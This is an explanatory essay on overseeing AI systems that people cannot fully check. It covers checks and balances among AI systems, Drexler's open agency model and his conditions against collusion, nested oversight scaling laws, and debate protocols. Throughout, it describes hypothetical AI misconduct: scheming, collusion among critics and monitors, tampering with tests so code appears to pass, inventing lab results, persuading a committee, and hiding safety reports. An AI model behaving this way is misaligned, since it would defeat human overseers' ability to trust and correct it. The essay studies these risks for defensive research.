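# Minimal-trust oversight of AI and the growing gap between AI and human evaluators

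## What it means to oversee AI while trusting no single part

Overseeing AI means checking what AI systems produce and stepping in when something is wrong. This is easiest when the people checking understand the work at least as well as the systems that did it. On a growing number of tasks they do not, so researchers have looked for ways to get reliable answers from AI systems that people cannot fully check and have no firm reason to trust. In one family of proposals, several systems check one another and a person settles their disagreements.

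Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, explains the idea in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* by imagining an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are manipulative, and the child cannot tell which. Karnofsky suggests that the child might get the applicants to evaluate and criticise each other, and would then only need to verify basic facts.

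Ajeya Cotra told this story in a 2021 guest post on the same blog to show how hard the problem is. An eight-year-old owns a trillion-dollar company and must choose someone to run it, with no trusted adult to ask and no résumés or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the money and power for themselves. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy, but could not tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. Choosing the candidate whose decisions best match the child's would leave the company run on an eight-year-old's judgement. A trial period would fail too, because a schemer can behave well until it ends.

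In all of these tests the child judges alone. Karnofsky's version changes that, but he acknowledges that it might fail. The candidates might coordinate against the child, or an argument between two adults about whether one of them is lying might be too hard for a child to judge.

A *minimal-trust architecture* is an arrangement of AI systems and people designed to give reliable results without relying on any single AI to be honest or correct. Each AI system or person in it is a *component* with a role. A proposer offers an answer, a critic looks for faults in it, and a monitor watches what the others do. The *human judge* makes the final decision when components disagree, perhaps with AI help. "Minimal-trust architecture" is a description, not an established term. Karnofsky calls the idea "AI checks and balances", and Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) proposes an "agency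 architecture" in which AI systems compete to draft and criticise plans and humans choose among them. Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021) uses a similar phrase for a different idea, in which a person looks into a question themselves while suspending trust in what other people say about it.

Much of the relevant research is called *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the term. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. A method that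 helps with one of these problems may not help with the other.

Scalable oversight and minimal-trust architectures overlap but are not the same. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, belongs to both. A single AI assistant that helps a person grade another system's work is a form of scalable oversight, but if the person has to take the assistant's word, the arrangement depends on trusting one AI. *Nested oversight*, a chain in which each system supervises one slightly stronger than itself, is harder to classify. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes each system that passes supervision as becoming the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time make a chain that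 succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Because such a chain relies on a single AI at every step, it would need independent checks at each one to count as minimal-trust.

### What people must still trust

Minimal trust is still some trust, and it falls on the rules, on the channels between components and on the human judge.

The rules settle who does what, what earns a reward in training, and when a disagreement goes to a person. Small choices in these rules affect what the systems learn. A critic rewarded for every objection will learn to object to sound work, while one rewarded only when the judge agrees may learn to please the judge. Karnofsky proposes giving the auditing system a different incentive from the system it audits. The audited system searches for answers that people rate highly, and the auditor searches for compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. Somebody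 has to write that rule and make sure that training instils it.

Channels determine what each component can see and what it can communicate with. Drexler assumes that builders can restrict the information each AI system receives, in development and in use, and he wants messages between systems to travel by a few limited paths. Adding more critics helps little if a proposer can send its critic a private message or alter the record that the judge reads.

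Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites empirical research finding that people are unreliable overseers because they lack competence or have harmful incentives. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the capacity to intervene into authority, expertise, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and, where several people share the duty, coordination. In practice, a person can easily have some of these without the others. An expert without permission to stop a system is no use as an overseer, and neither is a manager who has permission but has lost track of what the system is doing.

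*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including for safety evaluations, and warns that the human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. However, Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading laboratory using the scalable oversight protocols from the research literature in production. Having one AI review another's work is easy to set up, whereas developing a protocol with tested properties takes years of research. Companies seem to have adopted AI review well ahead of these protocols.

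### The capability gap

The *capability gap* is how far the AI systems exceed the human judge on the question at hand. It has at least four parts. An AI may know things the judge does not, such as the contents of ten thousand chemistry papers. It may have more skill, so that it finds a flaw in a proof that the judge would miss even with the same facts. It may work faster than the judge, and it may produce more than anyone can read.

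Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its content passes expert understanding. They point to software, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and that code from automated accounts received far fewer comments still. This is a rough measure, since cleaner code would also draw fewer comments, but it fits what some researchers at the laboratories say about their own work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom the paper quotes, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

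Different parts of the gap need different remedies. Adding reviewers or closely inspecting a random sample can compensate for the speed and volume of AI output. Neither helps much if no reviewer could understand the work even with unlimited time.

The capability gap is easily confused with the *oversight gap*, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. The capability gap is one cause of an oversight gap, but the two can change independently. A company that lets simple AI-written code through unread has an oversight gap and hardly any capability gap. The capability gap can also be large while the oversight gap is small, as when an AI finds in seconds the one sentence in a long archive that settles a dispute. No person could have done that, but anyone can then open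 the document and confirm that the sentence is there.

For the same reason no single number describes how far AI is ahead of people. The gap depends on the question. Engels and colleagues give this a mathematical form by borrowing the Elo rating from chess, which turns a difference in ratings into an expected chance of winning. They treat oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. If the guard's rating in that game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

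$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a guard 400 points behind wins about one time in eleven. The ratings in this formula belong to one particular game. General ability feeds into them at a rate that differs from game to game, and only within limits: below some minimum a player cannot play at all, and above some ceiling extra ability adds nothing, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw.

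A gap in ability that is manageable in one game can make oversight close to hopeless in another. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues calculate that nested oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time when the task is judging a debate. The rate falls to 13.5 per cent in Mafia, a party game of hidden identities, 10.0 per cent for spotting a hidden flaw that an AI has planted in a program, and 9.4 per cent in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control. The guards in these games were language models, so the figures don't estimate how well people would do.

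### Two senses of "horizon"

In discussions of AI progress, "horizon" can refer to two quantities. The *task horizon* is the length of a task that an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Feedback delay* is the time between giving an answer and learning whether it was right.

The time it takes to do a task can be very different from the time it takes to check the result. An analyst can write a ten-year forecast of the world in ten minutes, but nobody can score it for a decade. A program may take a skilled engineer a month to write, while automatic tests can check it in a few minutes. We can therefore infer little about the quality of AI systems' ten-year forecasts just from the fact that these systems can complete longer tasks than before.

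Feedback delay matters because AI systems learn from feedback. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating research into AI safety, gives the example of a business strategy. Whether the strategy made money is a clear measure, but the result arrives late, so a developer training an AI on such results would wait a long time for each one and collect few. *Short-horizon expertise* is skill at brief tasks whose results are soon known. *Big-picture questions*, by contrast, are questions of strategy, priorities or overall judgement that draw on many fields and whose answers are confirmed late or never. Whether a government should slow the development of a technology is a big-picture question, even if the written answer fills only a page.

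### Judging the work and judging where it came from

When results come late, a judge has to evaluate an answer by other means, and Carlsmith distinguishes two. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. *Output-focused evaluation* examines the book itself, as when a physicist works through the derivations and looks for mistakes. *Process-focused evaluation* relies on what the reader knows about how the book was written. Someone with no physics can still ask who the professors are, whether other specialists read the draft, and how well the professors' earlier books have held up. Most real-life evaluation mixes the two.

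Both output-focused and process-focused checks appear in the instructions for participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), who answered questions about a story with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. If the assistant quoted the story, participants could search the text to make sure the quotation was real. This checks the output and requires no opinion of the assistant. The instructions also warned that the assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, so one mistake would often shape its later replies, and advised resetting it several times. This advice is about the process, and participants could hardly have learned it from any single answer.

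The child in Cotra's analogy is too young to assess the candidates' plans and has no résumés or references to judge them by. Human judges of AI may drift towards the same position. Carlsmith observes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Judges must then rely more on examining the output, which becomes difficult as the capability gap widens.

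In his account, process-focused evaluation of an AI depends on generalisation, or whether a system that behaves well where people can check its work will behave equally well where they cannot. A scheming system could make the evidence misleading by being careful where people can check and careless or dishonest where they cannot.

Minimal-trust architectures are mostly meant to strengthen output-focused evaluation, since a critic's job is to point at something in the work that the judge can then inspect. But they also require evaluating how each critic was made, because the designers need that information to know whether three critics give independent opinions or effectively repeat the same one.

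### Three disputed points

Supporters and doubters of such arrangements differ chiefly on three matters of fact.

One question is whether human judges can decide well between AI systems that know more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the search for protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. When the judge is human, the hope is that critics can break a dispute into points small enough to check. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He writes that a giant team of ordinary online workers seems poorly placed to evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if the task is split into many parts and AI systems debate the relevant considerations in front of them. He thinks the prospects are substantially better when the work is only at the level of top human experts.

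Another question is whether AI systems that check one another fail independently. They might engage in *collusion*, cooperating to mislead the people they serve. Cotra reports that optimists expect to be able to reward one system for exposing another, while pessimists expect that systems with their own aims will gain more by cooperating with each other once they are collectively more powerful than humans. Even without bad intent, systems can show *correlated error*, making the same mistake because they share data, design or training. To a judge, agreement caused by collusion or correlated error looks the same as agreement between sound, independent checkers.

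The remaining dispute is whether AI expertise is still mainly limited to short-horizon tasks. If it is, the capability gap may be narrower on big-picture questions, and people may be better able to oversee AI there than in programming or mathematics. But the slow feedback that would hold AI systems back on these questions also holds back human judges. The gap could be small on a question where neither people nor AI can tell a good answer from a bad one.

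## The case for getting reliable answers from untrusted AI systems

The most developed case for minimal-trust architectures begins with Drexler's objection, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that most discussion of advanced AI imagines a single mind with goals of its own, so that everything depends on whether those goals are good. He expects that advanced AI could instead take the form of many services, each performing a task. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* compares this to human organisations, which already achieve far more than any one member could.

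Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* compares a single AI agent with an "open agency". A single agent holds its goals and plans internally, where people may be unable to read them, and carries out the plans itself. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt and several models write competing plans. Other systems criticise the plans, people choose one, and further systems carry it out in steps. Because one system has to act on what another has written, the plan exists as a document outside any single model. The work is divided into four roles: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing.

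### A drug programme in four roles

Drexler thinks drug development is one of the tasks that suit an open agency, because it needs many skills coordinated over a long time. He also addresses the well-known worry that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments, quoting a paper by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give one system so broad an order. Medical research already divides into laboratory work, project management, review by competitors, clinical practice and regulation, and different AI systems could help with each.

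Suppose a public research institute has eight years and a fixed budget to develop a drug for a lung infection that resists existing antibiotics. It gives the goal, the budget and the safety rules to several generative models, and each writes a number of plans. Each plan names a target in the bacterium, a family of compounds to try, the animal studies and the design of the human trials. A dishonest proposer might leave out evidence that its favoured compounds damage the liver, or ask for laboratory equipment that serves some purpose of its own. Rival plans help expose unnecessary equipment, because the institute can ask why one plan needs twice as much as the others. Critics rewarded for finding faults can search the toxicology literature for evidence the plan omits. A proposer gains little by being vague, since Drexler treats a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. But if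 all the proposers and critics share a blind spot, comparing their answers won't reveal the faults they all miss.

People then choose among the plans with the help of AI advisers. A dishonest adviser could exaggerate a plan's prospects, play down its risks, or learn which arguments a tired committee finds persuasive. Drexler traces part of this danger to the way developers score advice. Let $V$ be the benefit that results and $a$ the event that the committee takes the advice. An adviser scored on overall results does best by raising

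$$E[V] = P(a)\,E[V \mid a] + (1 - P(a))\,E[V \mid \text{not } a]$$

If the recommended plan is worth 60 units of benefit and the alternative 40, and the committee is equally likely to accept or refuse, the expected benefit is 50. An adviser that persuades the committee to accept with 90 per cent probability raises it to 58, so scoring the adviser on this figure rewards persuasion. Scoring it only on $E[V \mid a]$, the expected benefit if the committee takes the advice, removes that incentive because this value stays at 60 however persuasive the adviser is.

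The new scoring rule removes only the motive that the old rule created. An adviser with its own aims would still have a reason to mislead, and the institute would need rival advisers to point out that adviser's distortions. Drexler also warns that competition between developers may favour appealing advice over good advice. He still expects people to keep the final choice, because strategic decisions rarely have to be made in seconds and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options.

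Once the committee has chosen a plan, specialised agents carry it out one bounded step at a time. One makes the compounds, another tests them on bacteria, and another recruits patients. An agent might invent a test result to meet a deadline, or use its laboratory access for something nobody authorised. Invented results often come to light when the next step depends on them, because a compound that doesn't kill the bacteria will fail when another laboratory tests it. A false report about side effects that take years to appear would be much harder to catch. Budgets and schedules limit what an agent can do unnoticed. Drexler adds that a system with a bounded task gains nothing by gathering power for the long run, although this holds only if training gave it a bounded goal.

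Meanwhile, monitoring systems compare spending, milestones and safety reports with the plan, and people can revise or stop it. A dishonest monitor might approve a false milestone or hide the report of a patient's death. A second monitor with its own access to hospital records could contradict it, and so could the physicians, patients and regulators who already take part in drug trials. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that any sensible plan includes ways to change it. The paper therefore considers resistance to correction, which worries researchers who work on single powerful agents, a misplaced concern for an agency.

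The main check on each component, whatever its role, is therefore another component. If the proposers, critics and monitors cover for one another, the institute learns nothing from any of them.

### What makes collusion hard

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* uses six pairs of conditions to explain what would make collusion a losing strategy even for entirely self-interested systems. The 2019 report had five of these pairs, and Drexler later added one on communication. For each pair, he also gives an ordinary engineering reason to build the system in the way that makes collusion harder.

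| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Ordinary reason to build it the harder way |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part | Several proposers produce better answers |
| It can survive some defectors | A single defector ruins it | Several critics catch more faults |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and their aims conflict | Proposing and criticising are opposed jobs |
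| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| The systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision stands alone and others see little of it | A fixed model gives stable results |
| All of them know the circumstances, and know that the others do | They lack this shared knowledge | Each system gets the information its task requires |

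The first two conditions work together. Suppose that each of $n$ critics would independently expose a particular lie with probability $q$. The lie survives only if all of them stay silent, which happens with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If ten critics each have a one-in-five chance of speaking up, the lie goes unchallenged about 11 per cent of the time. Multiplying probabilities weakens a long chain of nested oversight, but here it makes the conspiracy harder to sustain. The calculation assumes that the critics act independently, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI checkers fail independently. It also assumes that one objection is enough to bring the matter to the human judge. If the institute followed a majority vote of its critics instead, six conspirators out of ten could get the lie accepted.

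Similar AI systems can collude more easily because they are likely to have goals that the same lie would serve. Each can also predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. Using ten copies of one model as critics is therefore much closer to having one critic than ten. A critic with a different training history that was rewarded for exposing the proposer has less reason to stay silent and is less able to tell what the proposer expects of it.

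Limits on communication make it harder for the proposer and the critic to agree on which lie to tell. If the proposer has left out the evidence of liver damage and cannot message the critic privately, the critic has to guess that the omission was deliberate and that staying silent will benefit it.

A proposer and a critic can also collude more easily if they will meet again. The critic might overlook a false claim in return for a later favour, and the proposer could punish a critic that broke the bargain. To do this, both need a memory and some view of what the other did. A developer can prevent it by using a fixed model that retains nothing from one problem to the next, so that each decision is in effect its only one. This suits a system that answers separate questions better than it suits an eight-year drug programme, where the agents need records of earlier work.

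The last condition is that the systems have limited knowledge of their own situation. A critic may be unable to tell whether a plan came from a possible ally or from a tester who planted a fault to see whether the critic would report it. In that case, even a critic that would like to collude risks being caught if it stays silent.

### Why the components need not be weak

Drexler intends this approach for systems of any ability, including those capable enough to see through it. He assumes that the components can answer questions at a superintelligent level, and he treats each as an actor that might have reason to deceive. In *The Open Agency Model*, he adds that the four roles describe relationships between systems and don't limit which systems can fill them, so an extremely capable model could take any or all of the roles.

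The conditions in the table concern what each system knows, whom it can contact and what it stands to gain. A more intelligent critic can find the subtler lies that a more intelligent proposer can construct. Strong critics are part of the approach's appeal, because people could use them to examine proposals that no person could examine alone.

In a footnote, Drexler considers a harder case, in which very intelligent systems might deduce from scraps of evidence that others like them exist, and arrive at the same conspiracy without communicating. He replies that such systems would also deduce that the arrangement contains others unlike them, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would see that joint deception was risky or unworkable. This reply depends on the systems being sufficiently different from one another. If they all descend from similar training, they would instead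 deduce that the others are allies. A sceptic can also object that a group much more intelligent than its designers may find a way to cooperate that the designers never considered.

Drexler thinks the burden of proof lies elsewhere. He is answering people who dismiss every arrangement of this kind on the grounds that advanced systems will inevitably collude. To defeat that claim, he needs only to show that some workable arrangement would prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. He quotes Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who observed in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions. This is a fair answer to the claim of inevitability, but it is much less helpful to an institute that has to decide whether its own ten critics are diverse enough.

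In a 2022 essay on why current research plans miss the hardest parts of making AI safe, Soares argues that dividing advanced AI into services fails in one of two ways. Either the separate parts lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and achieve nothing important, or one part has enough of it to raise the whole alignment problem. In the drug programme, a system that only predicts protein shapes and another that only schedules trials may never find the unexpected idea that would defeat the infection. A system that can find it may need to understand biology, laboratories and perhaps people, and then the institute still has a powerful mind to worry about. On this view, Drexler's plan leaves the central problem unsolved.

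Supporters reply that the objection rests on confusing two separate ideas. One is that developers can provide advanced AI as a set of services. The other is that AI systems will find it hard to collude under suitable conditions, a claim that places no limit on their intelligence. The individual systems can therefore be capable enough to matter. Pointing out that one of them may be powerful and badly aligned doesn't refute the argument, which starts from that assumption. Supporters can even accept that the plan bypasses the alignment problem, if the aim is to get useful work from AI systems before anyone has solved it.

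I don't think the reply disposes of everything Soares has in mind.

The same essay describes Soares's "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities suddenly become general but its good behaviour fails to keep up. The other components might expose this if it happened to only one of them, but if it happened to all of them at about the same time, because developers had built them by similar methods, the critics would become untrustworthy along with the proposers.

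### What the argument takes for granted

Drexler explicitly assumes that components are highly capable and that developers control what information reaches them. He bases the second assumption on the nature of digital systems, but a developer that lets its models browse the internet, or trains them all on much the same text, has given up much of that control.

Other assumptions are easier to miss. A critic rewarded for exposing faults opposes the proposer only if training gives it that aim, and the humans who choose must be able to recognise a sound objection.

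Drexler argues for the direction of each condition's effect, and claims that developers would often want the safer design anyway. The reasoning is informal and draws heavily on what we know about conspiracies among people. It gives no measure of how many critics are enough or how different they must be. The engineering reasons for choosing the safer design also have exceptions. Using one model for everything may be cheaper than maintaining several, and agents that remember their earlier work are often more useful than agents that forget it.

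Even a working arrangement would protect only those who used it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* acknowledges that incompetent or malicious people may build something dangerous no matter what careful developers do, and concludes that lasting safety also requires strong defences against such systems.

### Karnofsky's checks and balances

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) reaches a similar design with much less confidence. He imagines a company called Magma that expects to be able, within a year, to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and has between six months and two years to make it safer. Magma trains its systems by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a supervisor. A system might learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, for example by writing a program that tampers with the tests so that the program appears to work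 better than it does.

AI checks and balances are one of several protections that Magma could use, along with adversarial training and attempts to read a system's internal state. Karnofsky argues that an AI might catch such tampering when a person would not, because AI systems may think more like one another than like us. A checker needs only the particular abilities that let the first system see an opportunity for deception, not greater overall intelligence than people. In the drug programme, a proposer might notice that the trial software counts patients who drop out as cured. A physician could easily miss this, but another AI equally familiar with software might see it at once. Using AI as a checker also allows the checking effort to grow as the systems become more capable.

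This is in tension with Drexler's advice to make the components different. A checker that resembles the system it checks is more likely to spot a deception, but also better able to collude in it. Karnofsky wants Magma to vary both the capabilities and the incentives of its systems, which suggests a way to reconcile the two ideas. The checker should share the abilities that make the deception possible but have different aims. It is uncertain whether training can separate abilities from aims so neatly.

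Varying the systems also helps people decide how to respond to a warning. Some checkers rarely raise false alarms. Karnofsky's examples are a system that Magma has good reason to think is well aligned, and a system much more capable than the one it supervises, trained to report only very serious problems. One or a few warnings from such a checker could be enough to act on, even if nobody at Magma could follow the underlying dispute. Other checkers often raise false alarms, so people have to use them differently.

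A hypothetical example shows why noisy and careful checkers are both useful. Suppose that Magma has 1,000 pieces of AI-written work and that ten of them contain a deliberate deception. A noisy checker flags nine of the ten, along with 99 honest pieces. Only one flag in twelve is correct, so it would be foolish to shut down a system because of a single flag. But Magma can find nine of the ten deceptions by examining 108 pieces instead of 1,000. A careful checker might flag only three of the ten, but because it almost never flags honest work, each of its flags is a good reason to stop and investigate.

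Noisy flags could also help Magma decide where to apply its most intensive scrutiny. Karnofsky suggests re-examining some work that has already passed the normal checks, with a hundred times the usual effort. If such an audit found deception, he thinks Magma should usually conclude that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn others. Penalising the system and carrying on as before might teach it to hide the next deception more carefully.

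Drexler calls collusion readily avoidable, but Karnofsky is far less sure. He imagines trades in which one system gives up a reward now to keep people deceived, and more powerful AI systems repay it later. People make comparable sacrifices for a country or an ideology that they expect to outlast them. The repayment could even come from a system that does not yet exist, which would make a single-decision design a weaker safeguard than it appears. Karnofsky calls it a major open question whether advanced collusion would defeat AI checks and balances.

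Karnofsky also puts a condition on capability that Drexler's argument lacks. He wants Magma to advance in small steps and avoid having a new, poorly understood system that is vastly more powerful than the older systems people have had time to test. He expects his proposed measures would fail if AI systems became powerful enough relative to their supervisors.

People may still face many disputes between AI systems that they cannot settle. Some are easy to settle: if one system claims to have found an input that makes another misbehave, anyone can try the input. Judging which of two systems is lying when each accuses the other is much harder. Karnofsky thinks that being overwhelmed by such disputes would at least be good evidence that misalignment was a serious problem, and a company might use that evidence to gain more time.

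## The case that a weaker judge can settle disputes between stronger systems

Karnofsky's imaginary company could be overwhelmed by accusations between AI systems that nobody there can settle. The likelihood depends on how much a judge has to understand to rule correctly. Computer scientists have studied a version of this question since the 1980s and have found, encouragingly, that a judge can sometimes check an answer with a tiny fraction of the work needed to find it.

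### Checking a prover that nobody trusts

An *interactive proof* is an exchange between a powerful *prover*, which claims that a statement is true, and a much weaker *verifier*, which has no reason to believe it. Under the definition in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier should accept the statement if it is true and reject it with high probability if it is false, even when the prover is trying to deceive it.

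Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who can see a difference will always answer correctly, but a liar has to guess, and has less than a one in a million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row. Intelligence doesn't help the liar, because nothing he can see depends on the coin. Peeking at the coin would help, so the man still has to control what his friend can observe.

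In 1992 Adi Shamir proved a much more general result, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes as one of its starting points. He showed that a verifier working in polynomial time can check a prover's answer to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomial here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE sets no limit on the computer's running time, and for some of its problems every known method takes longer than the age of the universe.

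However, the proof needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, because the verifier's questions depend on it. Nobody has such a description of how people judge whether a contract is fair or a study is sound. Theorists therefore represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's result does not hold in general when the computation can consult an oracle. One way to recover the result is to add a second prover that argues against the first.

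### Two provers that argue

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters pursue only the line of argument they expect to decide the matter, instead of covering every consideration, such as the beaches, and every reply to it.

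All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat the claim as empirical and say it could hold for some questions and fail for others.

To find out how much debate could achieve at best, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that answers "true" or "false". Working alone, $H$ can settle only the questions it can answer directly. If Alice supplies a solution $x$ to a question $q$, then $H$ only has to check it, which is often far easier, as anyone who has checked a finished sudoku knows. If Bob can then raise an objection $y$, Alice wins only if she has a solution that survives every objection:

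$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply" clause, which lets debate settle harder questions. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. Chen and colleagues note that this remains true when the computation consults an oracle, which is the advantage of a second prover.

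The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge applies $H$ without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. But the theorem does show that a judge can, in principle, reliably reward correct answers to some questions whose answers it couldn't check unaided.

### A false total in a million payments

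Irving and colleagues show how this works with the example of counting prime numbers, and the same method works for a list of payments. Suppose a company's list has a million entries that really add up to £50,000,000. Alice claims the total is £50,000,700, and Bob disagrees. The judge doesn't have time to add up a million numbers.

1. Alice must give a total for each half of the list. She gives £25,100,000 for the first half and £24,900,700 for the second. The judge confirms that these add up to her original claim.
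2. Bob has added up the list himself and knows that the second half comes to £24,900,000. He challenges that half, and the judge can ignore the other 500,000 entries.
3. Alice splits the challenged half in two, giving £12,400,700 and £12,500,000. The judge checks the addition again, and Bob challenges the £12,400,700.
4. They continue in this way until one payment remains. Alice has to claim that payment 618,204 was £940. The judge looks it up, finds £240, and rules for Bob.

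Each round halves the number of entries in dispute, so a list of $n$ entries takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. A million entries take 20 rounds, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, and a billion take 30.

Alice can't avoid this by choosing her subtotals cleverly. If her total is false and the two subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be false too. She could spread the error over both halves, but then Bob could challenge either. If Alice's total is right and Bob is lying, she can give true subtotals every time, and he will end up disputing an entry that matches the list.

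By the end, the judge has done twenty additions and looked up one payment. The judge needs a copy of the list that neither debater can alter and a record of Alice's claims. The procedure would be no harder for the judge if Alice were a thousand times more intelligent.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. If the computation has $s$ steps, the judge needs to read at most

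$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, which are the location of the disputed step and the three values needed to check it. For a million steps that is about 23 bits. They prove that whenever debate can settle a problem efficiently, some version of the debate requires the judge to read only a logarithmic number of bits. But they too assume all-powerful debaters, and in the payments example Bob won only because he could add up each half of the list and see which subtotal was false.

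### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can go wrong when Bob lacks this ability. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is famously difficult to factor. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks some number $X$ and splits her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below $X$ and that there is no factor above it. Bob knows that at least one half is false, just as he knew that one of Alice's subtotals was false, but he would have to factor the number to tell which. If he guesses,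 Alice splits the half he chose, and repeated guesses will almost certainly end the debate on a small range that contains no factors. The judge checks that range, finds no factors, and wrongly rules for Alice.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust any argument that depends on factoring a huge number. The physics arguments worried them more because they closely resembled honest ones. An honest argument may also have many steps that all need to be correct, and a dishonest opponent can claim there is a mistake somewhere. The judge hears much the same exchange in both cases, so siding with the objector would let liars defeat long honest arguments, and siding with the other debater would let well-hidden errors through.

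Choosing steps at random helps only with some arguments. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge can check 100. If a single mistake can ruin the conclusion, the judge has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 1,000 steps are wrong. Then, if the conclusion is false, the chance of missing every mistake is about $0.9^{100}$, or 3 in 100,000.

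Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can establish only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to tolerate errors. They also believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

### Writing out every step

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues deals with the problem by requiring the whole argument in writing. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice writes out her reasoning in steps that a person could check, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, so the procedure is efficient for the debater as well as the judge. Bob can go through Alice's steps one by one, so she can no longer hide an error from him. He wins against a false argument even if she has unlimited computing power.

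The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are thinking of tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would need to read only a few disputed sentences of the contract.

This works only if there is a complete argument that people can check and that is short enough for an AI to produce. The debaters must also accurately predict how people would judge each step, since Bob uses those predictions to decide what to challenge. An AI that reaches its answer through reasoning people cannot follow may be unable to supply such an argument, even when the answer is right.

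People also disagree about individual steps. In a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, for instance, Alice might leave out a study and estimate that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who see the flaw is close enough to her estimate. To limit how sensitive the conclusion is to these judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that changing the probability of each judgement by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of reaching the conclusion by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$.

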